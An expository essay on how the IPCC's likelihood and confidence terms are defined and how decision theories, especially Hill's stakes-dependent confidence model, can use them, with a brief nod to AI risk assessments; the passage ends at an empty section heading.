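# Using IPCC likelihood and confidence statements in decisions, and what AI risk assessments would need to report

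## Reading the IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. Every five to seven years, several hundred scientists review the published literature and report on the state of knowledge. Each volume has a short Summary for Policymakers that governments approve line by line. Much of the science is uncertain, and the reports use a small fixed vocabulary to show how uncertain each finding is. Words such as *likely* stand for ranges of probability, and a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, rates the evidence behind a finding.

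Many IPCC findings carry both a likelihood term and a confidence term, and it is not obvious how a government, a city or an insurer should act on them. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill say they are the first to study this question. They propose a procedure that requires more confidence in the judgements behind a decision when more is at stake. The procedure is also relevant to groups that review AI risks for governments, because they too report uncertain findings.

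The procedure takes the IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms as its input, and their official meanings differ from the everyday ones. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines them.

### The likelihood scale

A likelihood term gives the probability of an outcome, which may be a single event or a quantity falling within a certain range. (Statisticians use "likelihood" for something else, and their meaning plays no part here.) The menu has ten terms:

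| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Seven of these terms make up the standard scale. Authors may also use "extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely" when appropriate.

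The ranges overlap. "Likely" means 66–100%, with no upper limit at 90%, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy, so an outcome with a probability of 65% can still be called likely. Each term also implies a range for the alternatives, so if an outcome is likely, all the alternatives taken together are unlikely (0–33%).

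"About as likely as not" is easy to misread because in ordinary speech "fifty-fifty" often means "no idea". Mastrandrea and colleagues rule that use out. Authors who use the term are claiming to know that the probability lies somewhere near the middle. If they don't know that, they must describe the state of the evidence instead.

Where authors know more than a term can convey, they should give a narrower range (90–95%, say) or a full probability distribution, which shows how probability is spread across all possible values of a quantity. Bradley and colleagues observe that the Fifth Assessment Report (2013–2014) rarely included full distributions and gave percentiles only somewhat more often, so for most findings readers get only a range.

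### The confidence scale and the grid behind it

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. To choose one, an author team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines of high-quality work.

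The two ratings make a grid of nine cells, and confidence rises towards the corner where robust evidence meets high agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tie the position in the grid to what a team may report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or likelihood |
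| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

Two teams can place their findings in the same cell of the grid and assign different confidence levels, and three of the cells have no instruction of their own. The system therefore depends on the traceable account, a passage in the chapter where the team explains how it rated the evidence and the agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts.

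The IPCC's confidence levels form an ordinal scale. High confidence is more than medium, but nobody has defined how much more, or whether the step from medium to high is as large as the step from low to medium. Any decision rule that uses these levels has to work with only their order.

Bradley and colleagues adapt a coin example from the philosopher Karl Popper that shows why a second scale is useful. Someone must give the probability of heads for a coin she knows nothing about, and then for a coin she has watched land heads in roughly half of 1,000 tosses. She may well answer one half both times, but she has far better grounds for the second answer. The evidence rating reflects that difference. To illustrate the agreement rating, Bradley and colleagues imagine a panel of coin experts. If all of them put the probability at one half, that answer deserves more confidence than if half the panel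 says zero and the other half says one, though the average is the same.

### Rules that change what a finding means

Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence is not a probability and is distinct from "statistical confidence", the kind used in a 95% confidence interval. "High confidence" does not mean that a finding has an 80% chance of being true, and a reader cannot multiply it by the likelihood to get a discounted probability.

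IPCC authors may omit the confidence level only when it is high or very high, so a likelihood given without one has one of those two levels. As Bradley and colleagues point out, every probability in a report therefore has a confidence level, stated or implied.

The guidance is less clear about whether a likelihood can come with less than high confidence. In their list of criteria, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for high or very high confidence behind any likelihood. The working group co-chairs are stricter in the annexes to the note (the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) and the accompanying Annex B), where they say that authors should assign a probability only at those confidence levels. The Fifth Assessment Report did not keep to this. For instance, it gave medium confidence to the finding that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. This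 lapse, if it is one, helps decision-makers, because a decision rule that responds to confidence needs findings at more than one confidence level.

IPCC authors may also omit these terms and state a finding as fact where evidence and understanding are overwhelming, as they did when they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". In two of the Fifth Assessment's three summaries, on impacts and on mitigation, the confidence term after a bold sentence also applies to the sentences below it, unless another term appears. An analyst who copies only one of those lower sentences can lose its confidence term without noticing.

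Some findings get no likelihood at all. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out six situations, from least to most knowledge:

- If the variable is ambiguous or its causes are poorly understood, authors give only the evidence and agreement ratings and assign no confidence.
- If they know the sign of an effect but hardly its size, they give a confidence level where they can.
- The same applies if they know the order of magnitude.
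- If they can state a range, they attach a likelihood to it when possible, and otherwise only confidence.
- If they can determine the probability of an event or a range of outcomes, they report it as a likelihood.
- If they can determine a distribution, or a set of distributions, they show it as a graph or as percentiles.

The IPCC may report only "high confidence that X will increase", which gives no probability to use in a calculation, even though the evidence may be excellent.

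Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to present low and very low confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they do so. A report may therefore omit the authors' best guess on a poorly studied question, even if a decision maker would like to have it. But because an improbable outcome can do great damage, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on tails, the extreme ends of a distribution, with numbers if possible and in words if not. They also ask authors to grade causes and effects separately, since high confidence about what would follow from an ice sheet's collapse does not indicate how likely the collapse is.

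### How the scales came to be separate

The IPCC's confidence levels used to have numerical definitions. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance paper in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report, and gave each of five confidence levels a probability range, with high confidence at 67–95%. The guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report (IPCC, 2005) had separate numerical scales for likelihood, the chance of an outcome, and confidence, the chance that a model, analysis or statement was correct. High confidence now meant about 8 in 10. The three working groups applied this guidance differently. The physical science group relied mainly on likelihood, the impacts group mixed the two scales, and the mitigation group used neither and rated evidence and agreement in words.

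In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. Two of its six recommendations on uncertainty bear directly on decisions. They are that authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and that they should stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The team writing the IPCC's new guidance note had already met in July, before the review came out on 30 August, and finished the note in November. The team kept the numbers on the likelihood scale but removed them from the confidence scale. The co-chairs explain in their annexes that a qualitative scale prevents readers from mistaking confidence levels for subjective probabilities.

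The change made the scales easier to tell apart, but it also made confidence levels harder to use in calculations. Under the 2005 guidance, a decision maker could, at least formally, have entered "high confidence" as 0.8 in a spreadsheet. Since 2010, confidence levels have had no numerical values.

The IPCC opened its seventh assessment cycle in July 2023, and no successor to the 2010 note seems to have appeared. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written by steering committee members for workshops held in Reading that February, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements, though the Panel has not endorsed the document. Revision is at least under discussion, since one aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's uncertainty assessments. Janzwood had earlier noted, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, that the framework stood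 unchanged despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint from January 2026, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, propose an updated version for evidence on climate policies.

### Two findings on climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming, in °C, after the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air has doubled and the climate has had time to settle. It summarises how strongly the planet responds to emissions, and both recent Assessment Reports grade it twice over:

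| Report | Climate sensitivity | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (2013) | below 1 °C | extremely unlikely (0–5%) | high |
| Fifth (2013) | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | likely (66–100%) | high |
| Fifth (2013) | above 6 °C | very unlikely (0–10%) | medium |
| Sixth (2021) | 2.5 to 4 °C | likely (66–100%) | high |
| Sixth (2021) | 2 to 5 °C | very likely (90–100%) | high for the lower end, medium for the upper end |

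The Fifth Assessment's finding on values above 6 °C has three parts. The outcome is that doubled carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 6 °C. "Very unlikely" puts the probability of that outcome at no more than 10%. "Medium confidence" grades the evidence and agreement behind the finding. It does not mean that the 10% ceiling has a middling chance of being right, and the authors do not add how high the ceiling would have to go before they could hold it with high confidence. (A reader who combines the three findings from 2013 soon meets apparent contradictions, because a probability for the middle of the scale also limits what is left for the ends.)

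The finding on the range from 2 to 5 °C in the Sixth Assessment is more compressed. The likelihood term covers the whole range, so at most 10% of the probability lies outside it. The confidence terms apply to the two ends and indicate a stronger case against values below 2 °C than against values above 5 °C. The sentence does not specify how the remaining probability is split between the ends. A footnote equates a "very likely range" with a 90% interval, which suggests exactly 90%, while the likelihood scale defines "very likely" as 90% or more. The difference is small for most purposes, but it can matter to someone whose losses all come from the top end.

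The history of this quantity also shows what confidence adds. The likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C is the same one the IPCC gave in its first three reports, from 1990 to 2001, so the likelihood statement alone doesn't reflect the large amount of research done between those reports and 2013.

### Why expected utility cannot take these findings as they stand

The standard theory of rational choice has a simple recipe. The decision maker lists the possible states of the world and what each option would lead to in each state. She gives every result a utility, a number for how good or bad it is by her own values. She also needs a probability for every state. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of the state in which it occurs:

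$$EU_p(f)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here *f* is the option, *s* runs over the states, *p(s)* is the probability of a state and *u(f(s))* is the utility of *f*'s outcome in that state. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. As Bradley and colleagues stress, the utilities should come from society or the policymaker, because they express values. A scientific assessment can supply only the probabilities.

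Suppose a planner has to choose between a cheap plan, which works unless climate sensitivity exceeds 6 °C, and a sturdy plan, which works regardless but costs more. In this invented example, the cheap plan has a utility of 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the sturdy plan has a utility of 96 either way. If *p* is the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C, the cheap plan has an expected utility of 100 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than the sturdy plan's only when *p* is below 4%. The Fifth Assessment puts *p* between 0 and 10%, which gives the cheap plan an expected utility between 90 and 100, so the finding is compatible with either choice.

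A range is sometimes precise enough to settle a decision. If the sturdy plan were worth only 85, the cheap plan would win for any *p* below 15%, which includes every value the finding allows. Bradley and colleagues regard such cases as rare, however. Real decisions seldom depend on a single threshold, because damage depends on the whole distribution. A distribution concentrated near 2 °C and one concentrated near 4 °C both satisfy "likely in the range 1.5 to 4.5 °C", but they imply very different damage.

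One response is to pick a number anyway. Bayesian decision theorists hold that a rational person always acts on a single probability distribution, however thin the evidence, and the philosopher John Broome applies this to climate policy. He concedes that firm probabilities are lacking and advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values". In the example, a planner who takes the midpoint of the range, 5%, builds the sturdy plan, and a colleague who finds 3% more plausible builds the cheap one. The finding supports neither number beyond including both in its range. Bradley and colleagues report that critics of the Bayesian view consider choosing a number this way too ad hoc to guide policy, especially when a lot is at stake. Broome's position always yields an answer, and the critics need to offer an alternative rule that does so too.

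Picking a number also leaves the confidence term unused. The expected-utility formula includes only probabilities and utilities, so changing "medium" to "very high" in the 6 °C finding would leave every expected utility in the example the same. Many people would rather bet on the coin with 1,000 recorded tosses than on the unknown one, and the preference seems reasonable, but a Bayesian who assigns one half to both coins has to value the two bets equally. Similarly, if the planner drops the word "medium" and keeps the 10% ceiling, she relies on that ceiling as firmly as on the finding that values below 1 °C are extremely unlikely, although the IPCC graded the evidence for the ceiling one level lower.

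## Choosing a decision rule that accepts ranked confidence levels

If a bet on either of the two coins from earlier, the one with 1,000 recorded tosses and the one nobody has tossed, pays 100 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails, a probability of one half makes each bet worth 50. For the tossed coin, the true value is very unlikely to be far from 50. For the untossed coin, the probability of heads could still be 0.3 or 0.7, which would make the bet worth 30 or 70. Valuing both bets at 50 leaves out this difference in uncertainty.

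### Broome's advice and the Dutch book argument

Broome would accept the figure of 50 for both coins. Bradley and colleagues quote his reason, which is that expected value theory is "very well founded". One well-known foundation is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person names, for a bet on each event, the price at which she would be equally happy to buy or sell it, expressed as a fraction of the prize. Someone can trade bets with her in a way that guarantees her a loss if and only if her prices break the laws of probability. Bayesians conclude that a rational person's degrees of belief must be probabilities.

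Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that the argument depends on two assumptions about prices. The first is that a person's highest buying price equals her lowest selling price. Suppose she knows only that an urn holds 100 black and white balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white. She may pay up to $0.1 million for a bet that pays $1 million on black, but sell the same bet for no less than $0.8 million. Hill sees nothing irrational in the gap. The second assumption is that prices are proportional to prizes, but she might well pay much more than 10 cents for the bet if the prize were only $1.

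A person who drops both assumptions can still avoid every Dutch book. Dropping only the assumption about buying and selling leads, under some further conditions, to a fixed set of distributions instead of a single one. Also dropping the assumption about proportional prices leads to the model Hill proposes.

This deals with Dutch books, but Bayesians also argue that people who depart from expected utility get into difficulties when they make several choices in a row. Hill leaves the details of that dispute to other papers. He thinks Bayesianism's trouble with thin evidence outweighs any advantage it has in handling sequences of choices, though Broome would presumably disagree.

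### Five rules for a set of distributions

A decision maker who uses a set of probability distributions calculates the expected utility of each option under each distribution. If the same option is best under every distribution, she needs no further rule. Usually no option is best under all of them, and she needs a rule for choosing between options that each have a range of expected utilities.

The coins are enough to compare the rules that theorists have proposed. For the untossed coin, let the set *C* contain three distributions, with the probability of heads at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so that the bet has expected utilities of 30, 50 and 70. For the tossed coin every distribution in the set gives 50. (These numbers, like the weights below, are only for illustration.)

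The simplest rule is maximin expected utility, for which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the axioms in 1989:

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C} EU_p(f)$$

Under this rule, the bet on the untossed coin is worth 30, so the decision maker prefers the tossed coin. Bradley and colleagues consider the rule easy to use but arguably too cautious, because it counts only the lowest expected utility.

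A weighted average of the worst and best case softens this:

$$V(f)=\alpha\min_{p\in C}EU_p(f)+(1-\alpha)\max_{p\in C}EU_p(f)$$

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures pessimism. With α at 0.75 the untossed coin is worth 40, and with α at 1 the rule becomes maximin. Some versions replace the best case with the mean.

Neither of these formulas has a place for confidence. Confidence-weighted expected utility gives each distribution in the set a weight *w*, with more weight for more confidence and all the weights adding up to 1:

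$$V(f)=\sum_i w_i\,EU_{p_i}(f)$$

With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the untossed coin is worth 50, the same as the tossed one. The rule always gives the same answer as averaging the distributions into one and then applying ordinary expected utility, so it cannot represent a preference for the better-known coin.

The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, changes this formula by passing each expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

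$$V(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi\big(EU_{p_i}(f)\big)$$

If φ flattens as expected utility rises, a drop from 50 to 30 lowers φ by more than a gain from 50 to 70 raises it. With the square root as φ and the same weights as before, the bet on the untossed coin is worth as much as a sure 49, so the decision maker slightly prefers the tossed coin.

The last of the five is the threshold rule of the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982). They grade each distribution by its reliability ρ, discard those that fall short of a threshold *t*, and apply maximin to the rest:

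$$V(f)=\min_{p:\,\rho(p)\ge t} EU_p(f)$$

Suppose the distribution with 0.5 has the highest reliability. The untossed coin is then worth 50 under a strict threshold, which keeps only that distribution, and 30 under a lax threshold, which keeps all three.

### Testing the rules: ranks or numbers

Bradley and colleagues ask whether a decision rule can work with the IPCC's confidence levels, which are ranked but have no specified distances between them.

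A decision rule that needs numerical confidence weights can't be applied with a ranking alone, because different weights that fit the same ranking can lead to different choices. The planner from the previous section has a cheap plan with a utility of 100 unless climate sensitivity exceeds 6 °C, in which case its utility is 0, and a sturdy plan with a utility of 96 regardless. Suppose she considers two probabilities for a sensitivity above 6 °C, 2% and 10%, and has more confidence in the 2%. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit that ranking and give the cheap plan a confidence-weighted expected utility of 97.2, so she builds it. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also fit the ranking but give the cheap plan 94.8, so she builds the sturdy plan.

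The smooth model needs the same weights and so has the same problem. Two other rules from economics also have this problem, because they adjust each expected utility by a number before taking the minimum. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) add the number, and Chateauneuf and Faro (2009) multiply by it.

Bradley and colleagues point out that even numerical confidence levels would not be enough to give each probability distribution a weight, because the IPCC grades statements such as "the probability is at most 10%", which a great many distributions satisfy. They also defend the IPCC for stopping at a ranking, since there is no obvious reason why a scientist who can't settle on an exact probability would find it easier to settle on an exact weight of confidence. Hill adds that experts can rank their confidence more readily than they can put numbers on it. An expert may know that she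 is more confident that one event's probability is above 0.5 than that another's is below 0.3, without being able to say whether those confidences are 0.7 and 0.6.

Maximin and the weighted average avoid the difficulty only because they don't use confidence. Someone must choose the set *C* before applying either formula, and neither formula specifies how.

The threshold rule is a less clear case. Bradley and colleagues list it among the rules that need numerical confidence, but Hill noted in a footnote a year later that Gärdenfors and Sahlin attach real numbers to reliability and use only their order, since the threshold only separates the distributions that are kept from those that are discarded. Their rule can therefore work with a ranking, but it does not say where the threshold should lie for a particular decision.

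### Testing the rules: beliefs or values

With expected utility, scientists can supply the probabilities and the government can set the utilities. Bradley and colleagues want the rule that replaces it to keep beliefs and values separate in the same way.

Maximin is unsuitable here because it uses a single set of probabilities to represent both a policymaker's information and his caution. Suppose two policymakers face a bet on an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. One uses every probability of black from 0 to 1, and the other uses only those from 0.25 to 0.75. The second may have extra information or may simply be less cautious, and his set doesn't show which. Ghirardato and Marinacci proved in 2002 that, among people who follow maximin and share the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when her set contains his. A scientific panel that supplied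 the set would therefore also supply a degree of caution.

The panel can't stay neutral by reporting every distribution that its evidence doesn't rule out, as Hill shows. After a million draws from an urn, half of them black, the only distributions that strictly contradict the evidence are those on which black is impossible or certain. The panel would have to either report all the rest, which would be useless, or narrow the set, and how far to narrow it depends partly on how careful one wants to be.

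The smooth model does better, at least in principle, because its weights express beliefs and its curve φ expresses an attitude to uncertainty. Hill doubts that its defenders can keep the two apart and also justify the rule. A decision maker with exact weights could use them to average the candidate probabilities into a single probability, so the defenders need to explain why she doesn't just use that. Hill finds one explicit answer, from Marinacci (2015), who argues that people may reasonably treat chance in the world differently from gaps in their own knowledge, because they have different confidence in the two kinds of judgement.

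Hill tests this with three cases in which scientists report the same distribution. In the first, they are sure of it, and the uncertainty comes from a chance process they fully understand. In the second, they are just as sure, but the process is deterministic and the uncertainty comes from ignorance. In the third, the uncertainty again comes from ignorance, but they have little confidence in any distribution and report this one only because the model requires one. Under the smooth model, a policymaker may decide differently in the first two cases, where the scientists are equally confident, but must decide the same way in the last two, where their confidence is quite different. This counts against Marinacci's defence of the model, though a better defence may exist.

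| Rule | What it needs to know about confidence | Are beliefs apart from values? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Nothing, but someone must fix the set | No |
| Weighted average of worst and best | Nothing, but someone must fix the set | No |
| Confidence-weighted expected utility | A number for each distribution | Yes, as in expected utility |
| Smooth ambiguity model | A number for each distribution | Yes, though Hill disputes the defence of the rule |
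| Gärdenfors–Sahlin threshold | A ranking, plus a threshold | No, because nothing separates the threshold from the beliefs |
| Hill's model | A ranking | Yes |

Hill co-wrote the 2017 comparison that ranks his own model as the best candidate, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. The test about rankings seems fair, since it follows directly from the IPCC's guidance. The test about values depends on a view of how scientists and governments should divide their work, and Bradley and colleagues cite the philosopher Katie Steele (2012) on how hard that division is to keep in practice.

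### Why a bus fare and a nuclear plant come out alike

Another drawback of a fixed set of distributions is that it doesn't change with the size of the stakes. Bradley and colleagues compare riding a bus without a ticket with building a nuclear plant near a town. Both carry a small, imprecisely known chance of a bad outcome and a large chance of a good one.

Suppose a free ride is worth 1 to the passenger, getting caught is worth −150, and the chance of getting caught is at most 1%. Maximin uses the worst case, 1%, which gives 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51, so she buys a ticket. If she instead uses 0.5% as her single probability, she gets 0.995 − 0.75 = 0.245 and rides free. Multiplying both outcomes by 100,000 to represent the plant gives −51,000 and 24,500, so the signs don't change. Under either method, she can't take the chance on the bus and refuse it for the plant, though many people would find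 that sensible.

The weighted average and confidence-weighted expected utility behave the same way, because multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the option's value by the same number and can't turn a loss into a gain. The smooth model can respond to the size of the utilities for some choices of φ, but *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) describes a plausible pattern of choices that the model cannot reproduce.

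*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) cites Baillon and Placido (2019), who found that people tend to grow less averse to unknown probabilities as they become better off overall. This gives Hill's approach only indirect support, because the finding concerns how well off people are more than how much is at stake in a particular decision, and it doesn't show that people are right to behave this way.

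In Hill's example, a regional governor has to decide whether to permit a factory whose fumes would damage maize if the wind carried them to nearby fields. The governor's meteorologists disagree somewhat about how likely this is, but he considers 1 in 100,000 a fair upper limit on their estimates and approves the factory on that basis. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance of pollen reaching the neighbouring fields is the same, because it depends on the same winds, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer comfortable relying on the estimate.

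Hill restates the problem with an urn of a million balls, red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at least one ball is red and that at least 990,000 are blue. His advisers, who haven't counted them, estimate that at most ten are red. He considers two bets:

| | If blue | If red | Value if 10 balls are red | Value if 10,000 balls are red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bet (the factory) | +$10,000 | −$1 million | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
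| Large bet (the modified maize) | +$10 million | −$1 billion | $9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

A governor can reasonably accept the small bet and decline the large one if he trusts his advisers' limit of ten for the small bet but relies only on what he knows for certain for the large one. Maximin can't represent this because it uses the same set of distributions, and therefore the same worst case, for both bets.

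### Hill's model

Hill's solution is to let the importance of the decision determine the set. His maxim is that more important decisions require more confidence in the beliefs they are based on. The model uses a utility function for the decision maker's values, a chain of nested sets for her beliefs, and a cautiousness coefficient for her willingness to act on beliefs she holds with limited confidence.

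A confidence ranking, as Hill calls it, is a chain of nested sets of probability distributions. A probability judgement holds at a given confidence level if it is true under every distribution in that level's set. Higher levels have larger sets, so a judgement must be true under more distributions and fewer judgements hold.

Hill compares this to a scientific community with the leading scientists at the centre, then wider circles that take in all full professors, all active researchers, and finally all members. The community holds a claim with limited confidence if only the leading scientists agree on it, and with high confidence if all members do.

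The chain has to meet several formal conditions:

- *Nested*: of any two sets in the chain, one contains the other.
- *Closed*: each set includes its own boundary, so the lowest expected utility across the set always exists.
- *Convex*: if two distributions are in a set, so is every average of them.
- *Continuous*: the sets grow without jumps. If one level puts a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the next can't suddenly put it between 0.1 and 0.9.
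- *Centred* (optional): the smallest set contains exactly one distribution, which is the decision maker's best estimate.

The continuity condition fits the IPCC badly because five confidence levels give a chain of at most five sets, with jumps between them. Bradley and colleagues use finite chains anyway and leave the technicalities aside. With a finite chain, a small increase in the stakes can move a decision from one set to the next and abruptly change an option's value.

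Hill proves that a chain of this kind contains the same information as a ranking of the distributions from more to less plausible. The ranking doesn't need to include how much more plausible one distribution is than another.

The stakes function σ assigns a number to each option. Hill uses the worst outcome that the option could have, leaving out states that the decision maker treats as impossible:

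$$\sigma(f)=-\min_{s}u(f(s))$$

The minus sign makes the stakes rise as the worst outcome gets worse. If utility equals dollars, the stakes are 1 million for the governor's small bet and 1 billion for his large bet.

The cautiousness coefficient *D* takes a level of stakes and returns one of the sets in the chain. Higher stakes must never lead to a smaller set:

$$\text{if } x\le y,\ \text{then } D(x)\subseteq D(y)$$

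In addition, each set in the chain must go with some level of stakes, so that none is idle.

The value of an option is its lowest expected utility over the set that *D* picks for it:

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in D(\sigma(f))}\ \sum_{s}p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

The decision maker chooses the option with the highest value. For the governor, let the narrow set contain the distributions on which between 1 and 10 of the million balls are red, and the wide set those on which between 1 and 10,000 are red. Hill supposes that the governor disregards his advisers whenever he could lose more than $10 million, so *D* returns the narrow set up to that point and the wide set above it. The calculation for each bet has four steps:

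1. Find the worst outcome. It is a loss of $1 million for the small bet and of $1 billion for the large one.
2. Use *D* to find the set. The small bet gets the narrow set and the large bet gets the wide one.
3. Compute the expected utility under every distribution in that set and take the lowest. The results are $9,989.90 and −$100,000.
4. Compare each result with the value of doing nothing, which is zero. The governor takes the small bet and declines the large one.

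Each option gets its own set, so a planner comparing a cheap plan with a sturdy one may judge the cheap plan by a wide set, because its worst outcome is terrible, and the sturdy plan by a narrow one.

### The axioms

Hill proves that a person's preferences satisfy six axioms (conditions on preferences) if and only if his formula describes them for some utility function, some continuous chain of closed, convex nested sets, and some cautiousness coefficient. The chain is unique, and the utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as in ordinary expected utility.

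Three of the conditions are standard. The person can rank all options consistently, small changes in the mixture of two options don't abruptly change her preferences, and she prefers at least one option to another. The remaining three are versions of the maximin axioms, adjusted for stakes.

The independence condition matters most. It covers mixing an option with a sure outcome, which amounts to scaling the option up or down and adding a constant. For example, suppose a gamble costs $1,000 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and a person can avoid it by paying $250. A smaller version costs $50 or nothing, and she can avoid it by paying $12.50. If utility is proportional to money, maximin requires her to pay to avoid both gambles or neither. Hill requires only that someone who pays to avoid the small gamble also pays to avoid the large one, so she may pay to avoid the large one and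 still accept the small one. More generally, under Hill's condition, raising the stakes can move a person from an option to a sure outcome, but not the reverse.

Under the usual monotonicity condition, an option whose results are at least as good as another's in every state is at least as good overall. Hill's version compares the two options as if they had the same stakes. Together with the other axioms, it implies the usual condition, so the model never ranks an option below one whose results are worse in every state.

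The uncertainty aversion condition is about hedging. In its usual form, a person who is indifferent between two options must consider any mixture of them at least as good as either. Suppose one option pays $400 if an event happens and costs $100 if it doesn't, and another pays $50 or costs $25 in the same circumstances. Because they win and lose together, mixing them provides no hedge. Under the usual condition, a person who is indifferent between them must still rank a mixture that pays $312.50 or costs $81.25 at least as high as either. Hill applies the condition only to options with equal stakes, so a person may rank this mixture as she likes.

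Hill adds a seventh axiom for the centred case. If it holds, the person follows full expected utility as long as the stakes are low enough.

A critic can use the theorem to locate what she disagrees with, but the theorem doesn't by itself show that rationality requires the model. Hill calls the adjusted independence axiom reasonable for someone who already accepts his maxim and the caution in maximin. A Bayesian accepts neither. She holds that an option's worst possible outcome should affect its worth only through that outcome's probability and utility.

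### Maximin and expected utility as special cases

If we restore the stricter maximin form of the independence axiom, the chain shrinks to a single set, *D* returns that set for every decision regardless of stakes, and Hill's formula becomes the maximin formula. If that set contains only one distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Between these cases, the model can combine both behaviours. With a centred chain, a decision maker uses her best estimate for trivial decisions and wider sets of probabilities as the stakes rise. This partly answers the complaint that maximin is too cautious. Under maximin, a person who uses every probability from 0 to 1 for a $1 billion bet on an unknown urn must do the same for a $1 bet. Hill's model lets her use a narrower range for the small bet.

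The same structure lets the model separate beliefs from values. Hill describes Ann and Bob, who have the same chain of sets and are both considering a $1 billion bet on black from an unknown urn. Ann uses the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1, and Bob uses the set from 0.25 to 0.75. Ann also believes that the probability is at least 0.25, since Bob's set is part of her chain, but she doesn't want to rely on that belief with so much money at stake. They therefore differ only in *D*. Hill proves more generally that if two people have the same utilities and the same chain, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when her *D* returns a set at least as large at every level of stakes. Scientists can then supply the chain, and the policymaker can supply the utilities and *D*.

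Bradley and colleagues concluded that Hill's model was apparently the only well-founded one that uses uncertain probabilities without asking scientists for value judgements or numerical confidence. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025), Hill still knows of no other. Economists have meanwhile developed models in which caution changes with the level of utility. In *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024), the numerical confidence functions used to value an option depend on how good the option is. In *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, the weights on events depend on the sure amount that the decision maker would accept instead of the option. Both models need numbers where the IPCC has only ranks, so neither can replace Hill's model here.

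### What the schema leaves open

Bradley and colleagues call Hill's proposal a schema. A decision maker chooses a set according to the stakes and then applies some rule to it, but the proposal doesn't specify the rule, the measure of stakes or the degree of caution. In 2013 Hill worked out one version in detail, maximin with stakes measured by the worst outcome, and he says he chose it to have something concrete to study.

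The rule used at the last step can determine which plan the planner chooses. Suppose her stakes lead her to a set of distributions in which the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C runs from 2% to 10%. The cheap plan then has an expected utility between 90 and 98, and the sturdy plan has 96. Under maximin she builds the sturdy plan. Under the weighted average, with a weight of 0.2 on the worst case, the cheap plan is worth 96.4, so she builds that. Under the unanimity rule, she prefers one plan to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Neither plan does, so the rule doesn't rank them. Bradley and colleagues regard such details as less important than the schema's ability to use roughly the information that the IPCC provides, but here they change which plan the planner builds.

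Hill treats the choice of this last rule as a second value judgement, separate from the cautiousness coefficient, so a government could be bold in one and careful in the other. The coefficient expresses how willing someone is to base big decisions on fragile beliefs. The weight on the worst case expresses how much they care about a plan that holds up across the whole set.

The measure of stakes is just as open. Hill lists the best outcome, the gap between the best and the worst, and the probability of falling below some threshold as alternatives to the worst outcome. Stakes could also be assigned to the whole menu of options instead of to each option, so that every option would be evaluated with the same set of probabilities. A government would face practical difficulties in measuring its stakes and choosing its level of caution. In 2013 Hill described the general problem of finding axioms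 for other combinations of rule and stakes as largely open. He later worked out axioms for the unanimity rule as well.

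## Turning published findings into nested sets of probabilities

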